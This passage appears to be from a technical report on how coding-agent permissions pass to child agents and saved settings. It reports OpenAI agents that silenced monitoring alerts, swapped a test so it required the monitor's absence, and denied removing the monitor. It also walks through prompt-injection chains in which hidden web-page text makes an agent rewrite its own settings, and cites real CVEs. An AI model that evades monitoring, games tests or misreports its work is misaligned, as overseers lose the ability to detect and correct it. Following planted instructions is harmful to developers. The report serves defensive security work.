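| Tools | Most of the parent's tools, including the shell and every MCP tool | The definition, which can remove tools or add MCP servers that the parent lacks |
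| Conversation | Only a task message that the parent's model writes | Starting the child as a fork, which copies the whole conversation |
| Instruction files | Every `CLAUDE.md` that the parent loaded | The definition, which can leave most of them out |

A parent's permissive mode overrides a cautious one in the child's definition. If the main conversation is in auto mode, `bypassPermissions` or `acceptEdits` (which accepts file edits in the working folder without a prompt), the child runs in the same mode. But if the main conversation is in Manual mode, a definition can set `acceptEdits`, which lets the child edit files without the prompts that the parent's edits would trigger. Definitions can live in the repository, so anyone who can change the project can change this setting too. Since version 2.1.267, a definition can't put a child in `bypassPermissions` unless the main conversation is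 already in that mode.

Tool restrictions can also have unexpected effects. If a developer forbids `git push` commands in the child's definition, Claude Code removes the whole shell from the child. To block only pushes, the developer can add a deny rule to the settings, which applies to both parent and child. The developer can instead add a hook to the child's definition that checks each shell command only while that child is active. Turning on a child's persistent memory gives it more tools, because Claude Code enables file writing and editing so that the child can keep notes.

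Removing tools from a child agent doesn't necessarily remove its access to credentials, because one process can read another's environment variables under the same user account. *Ring-0 by Default* tested this by asking a model to read a secret from another process. The agent revealed the secret in all five runs with Codex, four of five with Claude Code, and none with Gemini CLI, where it masked the value. All three products used the same model, and the paper attributes the difference to the model's behaviour, since no harness protected the secret. A child with few tools may therefore still reach the parent's keys if one of those tools is a shell.

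Permissions can also pass from child to parent. When a child running in the background needs approval, Claude Code shows the prompt in the main session and names the child. If the developer's answer lasts for the rest of the session, it also applies to the main conversation.

### A test of three products

*Ring-0 by Default* also tested whether child agents have less authority than their parents. It ran Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI headless, in fresh containers with no route to the internet. Each product ran in its default permission mode, a mode that accepts edits, and a mode that bypasses permission checks. In each of the nine combinations, the paper tested whether a parent and its child could write a file outside the workspace.

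A script issued the tool calls in place of the model, so the outcome depended on the harness, not a model's choices. The researchers checked each result by inspecting the container, because a tool's own output can be wrong. In all 45 runs, five for each combination, the child agent could write outside the workspace exactly when its parent could.

A child therefore inherited both its parent's restrictions and its parent's full authority. If a parent in bypass mode starts a child to summarise a log file, the child can write anywhere the parent can.

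The test covered one kind of access in one version of each product. Five successes in five runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as 57%, so the researchers claim only that they saw no exception. The runs were scripted, however, so chance should have had little effect. The result doesn't show which tools or conversation text child agents receive, or how often an attacker could exploit them.

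### Rules for roles and memory

Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, propose rules for what a child ought to receive. Their model is a tree of agents with a main agent, a₀, at the root, and every other agent has exactly one parent. Each agent b has a role ρ(b), such as planning or retrieval, and τ(r) is the set of tools and services that role r permits. The rule for access is

Access(b) ⊆ τ(ρ(b))

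which means that a child may use only what its role permits, whatever its parent can use. A child whose role is to tell jokes about history, for example, shouldn't have a shell just because the main agent has one.

The rule for memory concerns m(b), the text that agent b can draw on, including its conversation and saved notes. A child of agent a may have one of three memory modes:

- With full inheritance, m(b) ⊆ m(a), so the child can receive anything in the parent's memory.
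- With partial inheritance, m(b) ⊆ σ(a, b), where σ(a, b) is a part of the parent's memory that the parent selects.
- With no inheritance, m(b) = ∅.

The model also has a rule for stopping agents. By default, only an agent's direct parent or the main agent may stop it.

#### How one injection reaches every descendant

The paper then considers a framework that always copies the parent's whole memory, whichever mode the developer intended. Suppose a hostile instruction ε from a web page enters the main agent's memory, so ε ∈ m(a₀). When the main agent starts a child a₁, copying gives m(a₁) = m(a₀), so ε ∈ m(a₁). When a₁ starts a₂, the same step gives ε ∈ m(a₂), and so on at each level. Every descendant that starts after the injection therefore has the instruction in its memory, although the attacker planted it only once.

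Cai and colleagues describe this result as a worst case because it requires each parent to copy its full context to its child at every step. A child that starts with a fresh context receives the instruction only if the parent includes it in the child's prompt or task message. Depending on the model, a child that has the instruction in memory may still not follow it.

Removing the instruction from the parent doesn't remove it from existing children, because each received its own copy when it started. Similarly, if a developer withdraws a request after the parent has delegated it, the child may still carry it out.

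In Claude Code, a fork starts with its parent's entire conversation and the same tools, so it meets the condition of full copying. According to Anthropic, Claude can start forks without the developer asking for one, and this has been on by default since version 2.1.302. A fork can't start another fork, so full copying stops after one step. Other child agents get a task message instead, but the parent's model writes that message and could repeat the planted instruction in it.

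### The tests on OpenClaw

Cai and colleagues tested these ideas on version 3.13 of OpenClaw, the open-source personal assistant. They kept most of the default settings, turned on command-line access, and talked to the agents through a Discord server.

In a test of memory inheritance, the main agent was given a harmless rule to read a certain file and report its contents whenever a message contained the word "popcorn". It was then told to start a child agent to tell jokes about history, with no mention of the file. After the file was changed, the child received a message containing "popcorn" and reported the new contents, which showed that it had inherited the rule even though its job was unrelated.

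OpenClaw also gave child agents every tool except four for managing sessions. In another demonstration, the researchers got a child to run a disguised program and set it to start whenever the user logged in. The framework did not block any of these actions or ask for approval. The researchers also told one child to stop a sibling that was tracking the price of Bitcoin, and it did so without the parent's authorisation.

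The researchers repeated the attacks with models from MiniMax, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI, and the core behaviour appeared with all five. They conclude that the weaknesses belong to the framework and that changing the model brings no meaningful improvement in security. The evidence about the framework is good, because a framework that copies memory and doesn't check tools will do so with any model. The claim about models is weaker, because the paper reports demonstrations without success rates, and a model had no reason to refuse the popcorn rule. Also, in the GitInject tests on build servers, newer models refused some hostile instructions that older ones followed.

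Cai and colleagues examined two other open-source agents, Agent Zero and Hermes. Both start children from a prompt written for the child's role instead of copying the parent's memory, so an injection doesn't automatically reach every descendant. Neither enforces role-based limits on tools, though Hermes asks the user to confirm some critical commands. The researchers attribute the improvement mainly to these agents having fewer features, and warn that adding features could undo it.

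As a fix, the paper proposes a central registry outside the model. When a parent starts a child, the registry records the tools that the child's role permits, and the harness checks every call against that record. A parent can't grant anything it doesn't have, and nobody can change the record while the child runs. The paper gives no measurements of how well this design works. Its value would depend on how narrowly someone can define each role. A narrow role is easy to define for a child that tells jokes but hard for one that fixes failing tests, since that child needs a shell and a shell can do almost anything.

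### A denial that goes too far

Inheritance can also leave a child with too little. The open-source coding agent OpenCode has had both problems. Its planning agent can read a project but not edit it, so that a developer can discuss a change before any files are edited. A test in OpenCode's code reproduces an early flaw in which the planning agent could start a general-purpose child that could edit files.

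Passing the parent's denials on to the child closes that gap, but it created another problem. In *fix(task): subagent explicit edit:allow overrides parent edit:deny*, OrShmuel22 (2026) reported that children inherited a parent's ban on editing even if their own definitions allowed it. OpenCode applies the last matching rule, and the inherited denial came after the child's own permission. If a coordinating agent was banned from editing and delegated all of it to a specialist, the specialist would be unable to edit either. The contributor proposed letting the child's explicit permission take precedence, and the proposal was still open in late May 2026.

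The two cases need different answers because a denial on the parent can mean two things. For the planning agent, the developer wants nothing in the session to change files, so the denial should apply to every descendant. For the coordinator, the denial applies only to that agent's own job. If a harness stores both as the same rule, the rule doesn't show which one the developer meant.

OpenCode has kept changing its approach. On 8 June, it merged a change by remorses (2026) that lets a child keep its parent's permission to use folders outside the project. OpenCode's release notes describe children keeping the parent's denials as well. But according to OpenCode's current documentation, *Permissions*, a custom subagent "uses its own permissions, not a subset of its parent's permissions". By that description, a custom child of the planning agent could edit files even if the planning agent could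 not, unless another rule prevented it.

The same documentation describes policies, which developers can write to set limits that ordinary rules and saved approvals cannot override. OpenCode checks policies after those rules and approvals. A policy can deny an action they allow, but it can never grant permission. A developer could therefore put session-wide bans in a policy and limit each agent's rules to its own job.

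### Copy, narrow or declare afresh

An owner might let a release agent read code, run tests and push, but not edit, so that it can release only what other people have written. When the tests fail, the release agent starts a fixer agent, whose definition allows reading, editing and running tests. If P is the parent's set of permissions and D is the set in the child's definition, a harness could combine them in three ways.

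| Policy | Child's permissions | Result in the example | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | P | Read, test, push | The fixer can push, which it doesn't need to do, and can't edit |
| Narrow | P ∩ D | Read, test | The fixer can't do its job |
| Declare afresh | D | Read, edit, test | The release agent can get code edited, although its owner withheld that permission |

The comparison also covers the parent's reach, which is everything it can get done directly or by delegating. Copying and narrowing both leave the reach at P, because no child can do anything the parent couldn't. Declaring the child's permissions afresh extends it to P ∪ D, which here means reading, editing, testing and pushing. If a hostile instruction got into the release agent's context, the agent could have the fixer write a change and then push it.

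When each agent declares its permissions afresh, a parent's reach includes the permissions of every agent it can start, directly or through its children. To find out what the release agent can do, a developer would have to read all those agents' definitions. Narrowing avoids this at any depth because each step can only remove permissions, but it breaks the fixer. The owner could solve that by having a person or an ordinary script start the fixer, so that no agent has to hold permissions only to pass them on.

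Current products differ, and some use more than one policy.

| Product | What a child gets | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Copies the parent's permissive modes and plan mode, narrows its tools by definition, and lets a definition add MCP servers | Anthropic |
| OpenCode | Declares custom subagents' permissions afresh | OpenCode |
| deepagents, an agent toolkit from LangChain | Copies the parent's file permissions unless the child has its own, which replace them completely | LangChain's *permissions* |
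| OpenClaw 3.13 | Copies nearly all tools and the parent's memory | Cai and colleagues |
| Codex CLI and Gemini CLI | Gives the child the same write access outside the workspace as the parent | *Ring-0 by Default* |

The last two rows come from tests, so they describe particular versions and, for Codex and Gemini, only one permission. In deepagents, a child with no file rules inherits the parent's restrictions, but adding a single rule for the child discards all of them. A developer trying to tighten a child's access could accidentally remove the parent's denials.

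### What the child sends back

A child's report is model output, and the child may have read web pages or files that nobody reviewed. A sentence planted in one of them can therefore reach a parent that has more permissions than the child.

A child's report can also give its parent information the parent isn't allowed to read. In LangChain's example, the parent can't read a restricted folder but the child can. If the child quotes a file from that folder in its report, the parent receives the text without opening the file.

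Claude Code scans each report before the parent's model reads it. According to Anthropic, the scan inserts a backslash into text that imitates the harness's messages, so that it reads as ordinary text. It adds a warning line if the report mentions settings that turn off permission checks. The model also sees a header stating that instructions or claims of approval in the report do not carry the user's authority. In auto mode, the classifier also reviews the child's work and report.

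The scan checks for particular patterns and doesn't assess whether the content is malicious. A planted recommendation to install a certain package matches none of them, so it would probably arrive with only the general header.

The parent's model also needs to identify which agent wrote a report. In a further test, *Ring-0 by Default* had a child include a forged sender label in its report. Claude Code rewrote the forged label, and Gemini CLI wrapped the whole report in a JSON string, so neither forgery could pass as genuine. Codex CLI left the report unchanged under a plain-text label, and the forged line looked the same as a real one. The researchers didn't test whether the forged line changed what the parent did. None of the three products authenticates the sender.

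Anthropic notes that any tool call resulting from a report still goes through the session's permission checks and sandbox. Those checks apply to the parent, so they block a call prompted by a planted instruction only if they would also block it when the developer asked for it.

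## Can an agent's output change the settings that govern it?

On a developer's machine, the permission rules are mostly stored in ordinary files, and a coding agent's main job is to write files. If the harness lets the agent edit a settings file as freely as source code, one bad model output can create a permission that lasts beyond the session. Model output injection then leads to configuration inheritance, because the next session loads the settings the last one wrote.

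### From a web page to a saved setting

Suppose a developer asks an agent to summarise a library's documentation, and a stranger has hidden an instruction in the page.

1. The harness fetches the page and adds its text to the context, including the hidden instruction.
2. The model follows the instruction and returns a tool call that edits a file.
3. The harness treats the call as a routine edit and carries it out. The file holds settings, such as the commands that need no approval or the MCP servers to start.
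4. The harness reloads its settings, either at once or when the next session starts.
5. The agent can now run commands that used to need approval, or a new program is already running under the developer's account.

The planted text only has to work once, because later sessions inherit the changed setting without reading the page, and clearing the conversation doesn't undo it. The developer has usually trusted the folder already, so the trust dialog doesn't appear again. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), which studies the instruction packages that users add to agents, points out that a changed setting affects everything the agent does afterwards, not only work that involves the package that changed it.

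### Copilot and Kiro

In an early case, CVE-2025-53773, GitHub Copilot's agent could edit a project's VS Code settings file without asking, and one setting in that file turned off the agent's approval prompts. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, the discoverer's account, explains that planted text could therefore lead to full control of the developer's machine. Microsoft fixed the flaw in August 2025. According to Joshua Berkowitz, the update made Copilot ask the user to approve any configuration change that could affect security. Microsoft's *CVE-2025-53773 GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* states that customers had to act to resolve the flaw, and GCVE's *CVE-2025-53773* lists Visual Studio 2022 versions before 17.14.12 as affected.

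The GCVE record classifies the flaw as command injection, which describes the effect better than the cause. The agent wrote a valid setting to a file it shouldn't have been able to change by itself, and the harness applied it, so quoting or escaping the text would have made no difference.

Berkowitz reports that Copilot could also alter the files that define editor tasks and MCP servers. In November 2025, Microsoft fixed another flaw, CVE-2025-64660, which STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code* (2025) describes as improper access control, with no known exploitation. Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025) quotes a researcher's post that calls the August fix incomplete and links the two flaws, but a single post is weak evidence for the link.

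AWS disclosed a similar flaw in Kiro, its coding editor, on 2 June 2026. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026), Kiro's file-writing tool didn't adequately restrict writes to files that can make the editor run commands, such as the list of tasks that start when a folder opens. Hostile instructions in material that Kiro read could therefore cause commands to run when someone next opened the folder. The agent's permission rules don't apply to these tasks because the editor starts them itself, without a tool call from the agent. AWS fixed the flaw in version 0.11, offered no workaround for older versions, and credited the security company Cymulate.

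*When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary* (Fishbein, 2026) describes a separate flaw in Kiro, which Fishbein found with Eran Segal of Kodem Security. Kiro's agent could rewrite the user's list of MCP servers without approval, and Kiro then reloaded the list and started the servers. Kiro sometimes displayed a warning, but it reloaded the list whatever the user answered. In tests on versions 0.9.2 and 0.10.16, the attack succeeded within one or two attempts, and the developer had approved only fetching a web page. Fishbein and Segal reported the flaw in February 2026. In April, AWS told them it had deployed a fix, which they confirmed in version 0.11.130. Amazon decided not to issue a CVE number.

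An earlier report of the problem, Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro*, describes tests on the day of Kiro's release in 2025 in which the agent could add MCP servers and extend its own list of approved commands.

### Protected settings paths

The usual remedy is a protected path, a file or folder that the agent can't write to without explicit approval, even in modes that let it edit other files freely. Kiro's *Privacy and security* lists the `.vscode` and `.git` folders, workspace files, any file named `mcp.json`, and the file that controls what Kiro ignores.

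Kiro asks for approval before it writes to these paths. For ordinary files it writes first, and in its Supervised mode the user can then accept or reject the changes. Reviewing settings after the write would be too late, because the editor may apply a setting as soon as it changes, and restoring the old file doesn't stop a program that has already started.

Claude Code's protected paths include `.git` and `.claude`. Anthropic states that the harness never approves writes to them automatically, except in `bypassPermissions` mode and in plan-mode sessions where that mode is available. Anthropic recommends using `bypassPermissions` only in isolated environments such as containers. Deny rules still apply in this mode, so a developer can forbid such edits.

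A check on the agent's file-editing tool covers only some of the ways in which a settings file can change.

| How the settings file changes | What a check on the editing tool would miss |
|---|---|
| The agent edits it by name | Nothing, if the list of protected paths is complete |
| The agent edits a link that leads to it | The real destination, unless the harness follows the link first |
| The agent runs a shell command that writes to it | The write, because it doesn't go through the tool |
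| A program outside the agent writes to it | The write, because the harness isn't involved |
| The harness saves an answer to an approval prompt | The change, because the agent makes no edit |

Wiz's *GhostApproval* reports that an approval box can name a different file from the one the agent changes. By July 2026, according to The Hacker News, three of the six affected vendors had fixed this and two had acknowledged it. Anthropic disputed that it was a bug, arguing that the developer had trusted the folder and approved the edit, though current versions of Claude Code warn about links that cause this mismatch. The argument is weak if the box names the wrong file, because the developer approved a different edit.

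Shell commands are harder to check, since a command's text may not show which files it will change. Kiro has a separate approval process for them. According to its documentation, Kiro compares only the start of a command with the user's list of trusted commands, so a broad entry could allow a command that writes to a protected file.

Kiro's *Capability-based permissions* describes a stricter system in version 1.0. A single rule about writing files applies to every file-writing tool, the strictest matching rule wins, and users can't loosen the built-in rules. Kiro also keeps its permission files outside the repository, so a cloned project can't supply them. That location doesn't stop the agent from changing them, because the server list in Fishbein's report was also outside the repository. Shell commands are a separate capability, so developers have to write rules for them too. A sandbox that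 blocks writes to settings files would also apply to any process a shell command starts.

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), a July report for the company Pillar Security, describes how trusted programs outside a sandbox may act on files that an agent wrote inside it. The list of protected paths therefore has to include both the agent's own settings and files that other programs treat as instructions.

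Ordinary malware already changes an agent's settings without going through the agent. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes Mini Shai-Hulud, which compromised about 323 packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code, in May 2026. It added a start-up hook to Claude Code's project settings and a task to VS Code's, so its password-stealing code ran again whenever a developer returned to the project. No model took part in the spread, and Claude Code had no edit to ask the developer to approve. Someone cleaning up after such an attack has to inspect the hooks, tasks and other start-up settings, because clearing the agent's conversation history doesn't remove them.

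### Who wrote this rule?

If a harness can't prevent every unwanted write, it needs a record of who wrote each file so that it can recognise such a write when it next loads the file. Cohen and colleagues recommend tracking which files came from the user, the repository and the agent.

Current harnesses often infer who wrote a file from its location. Claude Code does this even with a local settings file that came with the repository. Instruction files have the same problem. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* observes that an agent has no way to tell whether the user wrote an entry or an installed package inserted it.

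Some coding agents let plugins and remote services answer approval prompts in the user's place. According to Claude Code's documentation, such an answer can't override the operator's deny rules. *When Answering Is Administering* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) found that this holds for each decision but can fail over a whole run, because an answer can also change the rules that the harness uses for later decisions, without anyone editing a file directly. In the paper's demonstration, a remote service with no access to the operator's files removed the rule that protected a project's secrets. The agent could then read the secrets in that session and the next, even inside the vendor's strict sandbox.

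Fei and colleagues argue that a harness that doesn't record who set each rule can safely accept only updates that leave every currently denied call denied. This is inconvenient when, for example, a developer and their company have both denied `git push` and the developer now wants to allow it. Without a record, the harness can't tell the two denials apart, so it has to keep both. With a record, it can remove the developer's denial and keep the company's. Their analysis correctly predicted whether the operator's restrictions would survive in all thirteen permission designs they examined, across ten agent systems. They wrote down some of the predictions before running the products.

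A record of who changed each file needs protection too, because an agent that can edit it can attribute its own changes to someone else. A file with no entry in the record should count as untrusted. Otherwise, changes that malware writes directly to the disk would be attributed to the developer.

### Taint that outlasts the session

*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* combines sealed settings and a record of origin in a formal model. This extends the paper's cautious rule about taint from one session to the next. The main definitions are as follows:

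- An exposed read occurs when a file's contents reach the model or another component with authority, such as a settings loader. Loading a settings file counts even if the model never sees it.
- An opaque read occurs when a trusted local program reads the file and returns only a limited result, such as an error code.
- A session is contaminated once it has made an exposed read of an untrusted source.
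- A file is tainted if an attacker controls it, if it came from outside, or if a contaminated session wrote it.
- A high-risk action is one that can preserve, carry out or spread the untrusted influence, such as running a shell command, changing a permission or messaging another agent.

Let W(f, t₁) be a tainted write to file f at time t₁, R(f, t₂) an exposed read of the same file, and A(t₃) a high-risk action. The defence aims to ensure that

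there are no f and t₁ < t₂ < t₃ such that W(f, t₁), R(f, t₂) and A(t₃) all occur.

Breaking any one step is enough to stop the attack, so the defence can treat different kinds of file differently. The harness seals settings files so that the agent can't write to them while it runs, and only an outside channel, such as a signed administrative update, can change them. The agent can write ordinary files, but the harness won't load a tainted one into a session that can still take high-risk actions. After a session reads an untrusted web page, the harness denies high-risk actions or holds them for approval.

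In the documentation page example, the agent could still write its summary, but the hidden instruction couldn't change the settings. If the agent saved the summary as a project note, the note would be tainted. A new session would start clean, but it would lose its high-risk abilities if it loaded the note. Removing the taint label takes a fixed format check, a verified signature or a person's explicit approval.

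The proof that this defence works considers two cases. If hostile text comes back through a file, someone must have written the file before the session read it, and the harness refuses the read. If the text arrives directly from outside, the harness contaminates the session and blocks the high-risk action. The logic is simple, and most of the difficulty lies in the four assumptions. The proof assumes that the harness handles every exposed read and high-risk action, that labels survive between sessions and stay with the file itself rather than its path, that the harness can recognise a trusted starting state, and that only something outside the model may clear a label.

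The routes in the table above break some of these assumptions. A link lets a program reach a file through a different path, and malware that writes directly to the disk leaves no label. The paper acknowledges that systems with unmanaged file access need further enforcement from the operating system or a container, and a coding agent with an unrestricted shell is such a system.

The researchers tested the defence on one open-source agent framework, where it stopped every attack they had demonstrated while legitimate work continued. They haven't yet published how much it slows an agent down. The defence could inconvenience programmers, because an agent that had read a stranger's bug report would need approval to run shell commands, including tests. If developers approve such requests out of habit, an attack could still get through.

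Sealing settings also has a drawback, because developers often want an agent to add a hook or improve its own tools. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) finds that researchers and product developers favour editable tools, memories and harnesses because people can limit, inspect and reverse the changes. It suggests letting agents propose such changes and using independent checks to decide whether to adopt them. This is compatible with sealing as long as the agent can't edit the checks.

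### Weakened controls without an attacker

Embrace The Red, writing about Kiro, notes that a model could also compromise a developer's machine by mistake or to finish a task. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (The Pulse of NH, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI described two cases of agents weakening safety controls during ordinary engineering work. The agents changed monitoring, not permission rules, but monitoring determines whether anyone finds out when an agent misbehaves.

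On 3 October, an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol was building test tasks from employees' feedback in Slack. A researcher had told it not to post anything there while searching. According to SMARTmania's *Agent OpenAI vyhodil z kódu bezpečnostní monitoring*, the agent applied this instruction to automatic security alerts 82 messages later, while repairing the pipeline. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) adds that the agent had at first treated the alerts as exempt, and that its subagent had warned against silencing them. The agent then changed its decision, and the subagent emptied the lists of people who receive the alerts, so the monitor kept recording but its alerts reached no one.

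In the second case, which OpenAI discovered on 6 October, an agent running GPT-6 Astra was copying part of a program from a reference version that had no monitor. Another agent had told it never to disable monitoring. When it delegated the job to a subagent, it weakened this instruction, asking for monitoring "as appropriate" to the reference code. The migration removed the monitor and replaced the test that required the monitor with one that required its absence. When the user asked, the agent denied having removed the monitor.

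The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents "interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken" the monitoring. OpenAI suggests that this may be "benign" over-persistence but says it has no satisfying explanation. Its researchers plan paired evaluations to find out whether the models misunderstand why monitoring matters or tend to evade it, which two incidents can't settle.

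Taint tracking is a poor defence here because there was no hostile text, and the agents misread instructions from people they were meant to obey. A protected path could have helped if it had covered the alert lists, the monitoring code and the test. The test alone gave no protection because the agent could edit both the test and the code it checked.

OpenAI has since updated Auto-Review, the automated reviewer it requires for internal use of Codex, to block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to stop any type of workload that lacks an adequate monitoring case. SMARTmania reports that Codex's own monitoring is harder to switch off because it runs in the service that processes the model's requests, which the agent can't reach. But in several earlier cases, according to Help Net Security, an agent that was itself still monitored launched a new deployment with monitoring turned off.

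## How common are over-broad permissions, and how often do they cause harm?

Most of the cases so far concern a single product, company or set of tests. They show what can go wrong, but not how many projects are exposed or how often harm occurs. Researchers at the software company Red Hat have since counted risky agent settings in thousands of public repositories.

### Settings in public repositories

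Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026), in *Scanning the Harness*, searched GitHub's topic labels, project descriptions that mention agent configuration files, thirty curated lists and several plugin marketplaces, and found 9,295 candidates. They dropped 3,065 with no agent component, 1,633 with only instruction files, and 1,322 with a single kind of component and fewer than five skills. (A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task.) They removed another 104 as duplicates, as failed scans or in a final pass, which left 3,171.

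Of these, 2,660 are "setups", which combine at least two kinds of component, such as skills and MCP servers. The other 511 are collections of reusable skills.

A count of permissions can reasonably leave out repositories that contain only instruction files, since those files can't grant any. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) found many bloated instruction files in 100 popular projects, but bloat is a quality problem and gives an agent no extra power. Because of this exclusion, the rates below describe projects whose owners had already put some work into agent settings, and the rates for GitHub as a whole would be lower.

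Kapner and colleagues counted three conditions as security exposures.

An unpinned helper package is an MCP server that a project's configuration names without a version number. The program that fetches the package may download a newer version, so the code can change while the configuration stays the same. If an attacker takes over the package, the next update can include the attacker's code.

A broad execution grant is an allow rule for every shell command, or for a program that can run almost anything. For example, `Bash(python:*)` lets the agent run any Python program.

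A broad skill preapproval lets an agent use powerful tools without asking while it follows a skill. In Claude Code, the `allowed-tools` field grants this approval, which lasts for the turn that invokes the skill and ends with the user's next message. The field only adds approvals, although its name suggests a limit, so the agent can still request every other tool.

| Condition | Setups affected (of 2,660) | Share of all setups | Share of setups with the relevant component |
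|---|---|---|---|
| Unpinned helper package | 260 | 9.8% | 24.5% of those with MCP configuration |
| Broad execution grant | 67 | 2.5% | 12.6% of those with hooks or settings |
| Broad skill preapproval | 101 | 3.8% | 5.1% of those with skills |
| Any of the three | 409 | 15.4% | |

The last column is often more useful, since a project with no MCP servers can't have an unpinned one. Even there, the 12.6% is probably too low for projects with an allow list, because the group also includes projects that have only hooks.

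Only 165 setups (6.2%) have a broad execution grant or a broad skill preapproval, so quoting 15.4% as the share of projects with over-broad permissions would overstate it. The other 244 setups in the 15.4% have an unpinned package and nothing else on the list. An unpinned package is a real weakness, especially because a local MCP server runs with the user's full access, but it is a supply-chain problem rather than a permissions problem.

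Whether a broad permission is excessive depends on the agent's task. A project whose whole build consists of Python scripts may have a good reason to allow Python. Kapner and colleagues didn't ask maintainers about their intentions, and they describe the 409 setups as having a decision worth reviewing.

### From a line in a file to an action

*Scanning the Harness* separates three layers of evidence, and the Python rule shows how they differ. The first is that the rule is declared in a settings file at a particular commit. The second is the meaning a product gives the rule, which for Claude Code is that Python commands can run without a prompt. The third is that an actual deployment exercises the rule, meaning a developer has cloned the project and trusted the folder, the model requests a Python command, and no deny rule or sandbox blocks it.

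The scan directly measured only the first layer. Kapner and colleagues read the vendors' documentation for the second and didn't measure the third. They didn't run any agents and had no information about workspace trust, sandboxes or the credentials on anyone's machine.

A setting's effect can change even when the settings file doesn't. According to the documentation that Kapner and colleagues consulted, Claude Code has ignored `bypassPermissions` in a project's shared or local settings file since version 2.1.257. A repository that requested this mode in the spring may still contain the line, which now does nothing. Kapner and colleagues excluded this setting from their main rates.

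Detecting risks that arise from a combination of declarations was even harder. An experimental rule flagged six repositories where one component appeared to read a credential and another could send it over the network. Five were using a key with the service that had issued it. In the sixth, the scanner had mistaken code that counts tokens for code that reads a secret.

#### A misread permission

The first count was too high because the scanner misclassified one kind of rule. The Unix program `find` searches for files, and one of its options runs another command on each file it finds, so the scanner treated an allow rule for `find` with a wildcard as permission to run anything.

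As an exception, a wildcard rule for `find` in Claude Code doesn't approve the forms that run another command or delete files, so the harness still asks about those. Correcting the mistake removed 62 findings. It also took 16 repositories, almost a fifth of those first flagged, out of the broad-execution category, leaving the 67 in the table.

To guard against errors like this, Kapner and colleagues used a second script to download the flagged repositories again and check the findings independently. Across the whole audit, it confirmed 98.7% of the findings it could settle. But it used the same mistaken definition of a dangerous rule, so it confirmed the `find` errors too. Nobody can judge a permission rule without knowing how a particular version of the harness applies it.

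The scanner probably also misses some over-broad permissions. Its list of dangerous programs leaves out some build tools that run code and some rules for Git, and nobody has checked the unflagged repositories for missed cases.

The choice of rules affects the measured rate much more than disputes over individual findings do. A language model judged the doubtful cases, and one of the researchers then reviewed the results by hand, agreeing with the recorded labels in 93.3% of 743 cases but in only 70.7% of the 157 that the model had judged. The combined rate for the three exposures and three format faults, such as a subagent definition without a description, is 17.9% of setups. It would be 17.8% if every disputed finding were rejected and 18.3% if all were accepted. With all 31 rules that the researchers first considered, it would be 25.5%.

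#### Settings outside the repository

A scan of public repositories misses a developer's user file, which stays on the developer's machine. In the earlier five-command example, a scan would find the two commands that the project's file allows but not the three that the developer's file allows. Scans also miss approvals that people save with "don't ask again", unless someone commits the file that holds them. The study therefore provides little evidence about inheritance from the user scope.

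This also means the published rates could overstate or understate effective permissions. A contributor to a project with a restrictive shared file could still have an agent that can run anything, and a company could block most of what a permissive shared file allows.

The sample is also unrepresentative in ways that are hard to correct. The search favoured projects that advertise their agent tooling and couldn't include private company code. Large repositories are more likely to contain at least one flagged line. Widely used and abandoned projects also count equally in the rates.

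### OWASP's incident records

Counting over-broad settings doesn't measure how often they cause harm. The largest body of evidence on harm is the one behind the 2026 edition of the OWASP list.

Steve Wilson, co-chair of the OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that it collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. Classifiers sorted the 6,639 records that had enough detail into risk categories. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that these records counted for 25% of the ranking and a vote by practitioners for 75%. The project leaders gave the vote more weight because they didn't want "one noisy year of data" to overturn practitioners' judgement. The records could still move an entry up or down a tier where they differed sharply from the vote.

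| Risk | 2025 rank | 2026 rank | What lay behind the 2026 rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | Voters put it first, but it would miss the top ten on incidents alone |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | Vote and incidents matched closely |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | Vote and incidents both supported the rise |
| Unbounded consumption (runaway use and cost) | 10 | 6 | Voters gave it more weight than before |
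| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Voters put it near the bottom, and incidents near the top |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 | Other risks overtook it, although its scope grew |

The expert vote and the incident record broadly agree on excessive agency. In OWASP's (2026) announcement, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity calls it the risk on which expert judgement and the record "agree most clearly". Invicti instead describes sensitive information disclosure as the only entry on which the two fully agree, and Infosecurity Magazine also reports a close match there. Bargury's account is weaker because his company sells protection for agents, but none of the three sources suggests that the incident record contradicts the rise of excessive agency.

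The small number of recorded prompt injection incidents has several possible explanations. According to Help Net Security, OWASP attributes it to a "defense effect", in which teams work hard to block injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if successful attacks were simply rare. Classification could also lower the count. When planted text leads an agent to delete data, the public record may describe the deletion without mentioning the text, and a classifier could then reasonably file the case under excessive agency.

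Misinformation can lead an agent to do damage without any attacker. According to project leaders quoted by Help Net Security, model outputs now drive tool calls and authorise actions, so a confident mistake can spread through a whole system. For example, an agent could act while wrong about which server it is connected to, and the harm would depend on its permissions.

The new ranking can't show how often excessive agency causes harm. That would require knowing how many agents were running, with what permissions, and how many of them never caused trouble. The ranking also shows only the order of the risks, so output handling could have become more dangerous in 2026 and still have fallen if the risks now above it grew faster. Advait Patel, who created the security tool DockSec, told ReversingLabs that the fall was "a relative move on a crowded list".

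Counting all 6,639 records as incidents is also generous, because vulnerability databases record flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them. For example, the record for the flaw Novee found in Claude Code's web tool lists no known exploitation.

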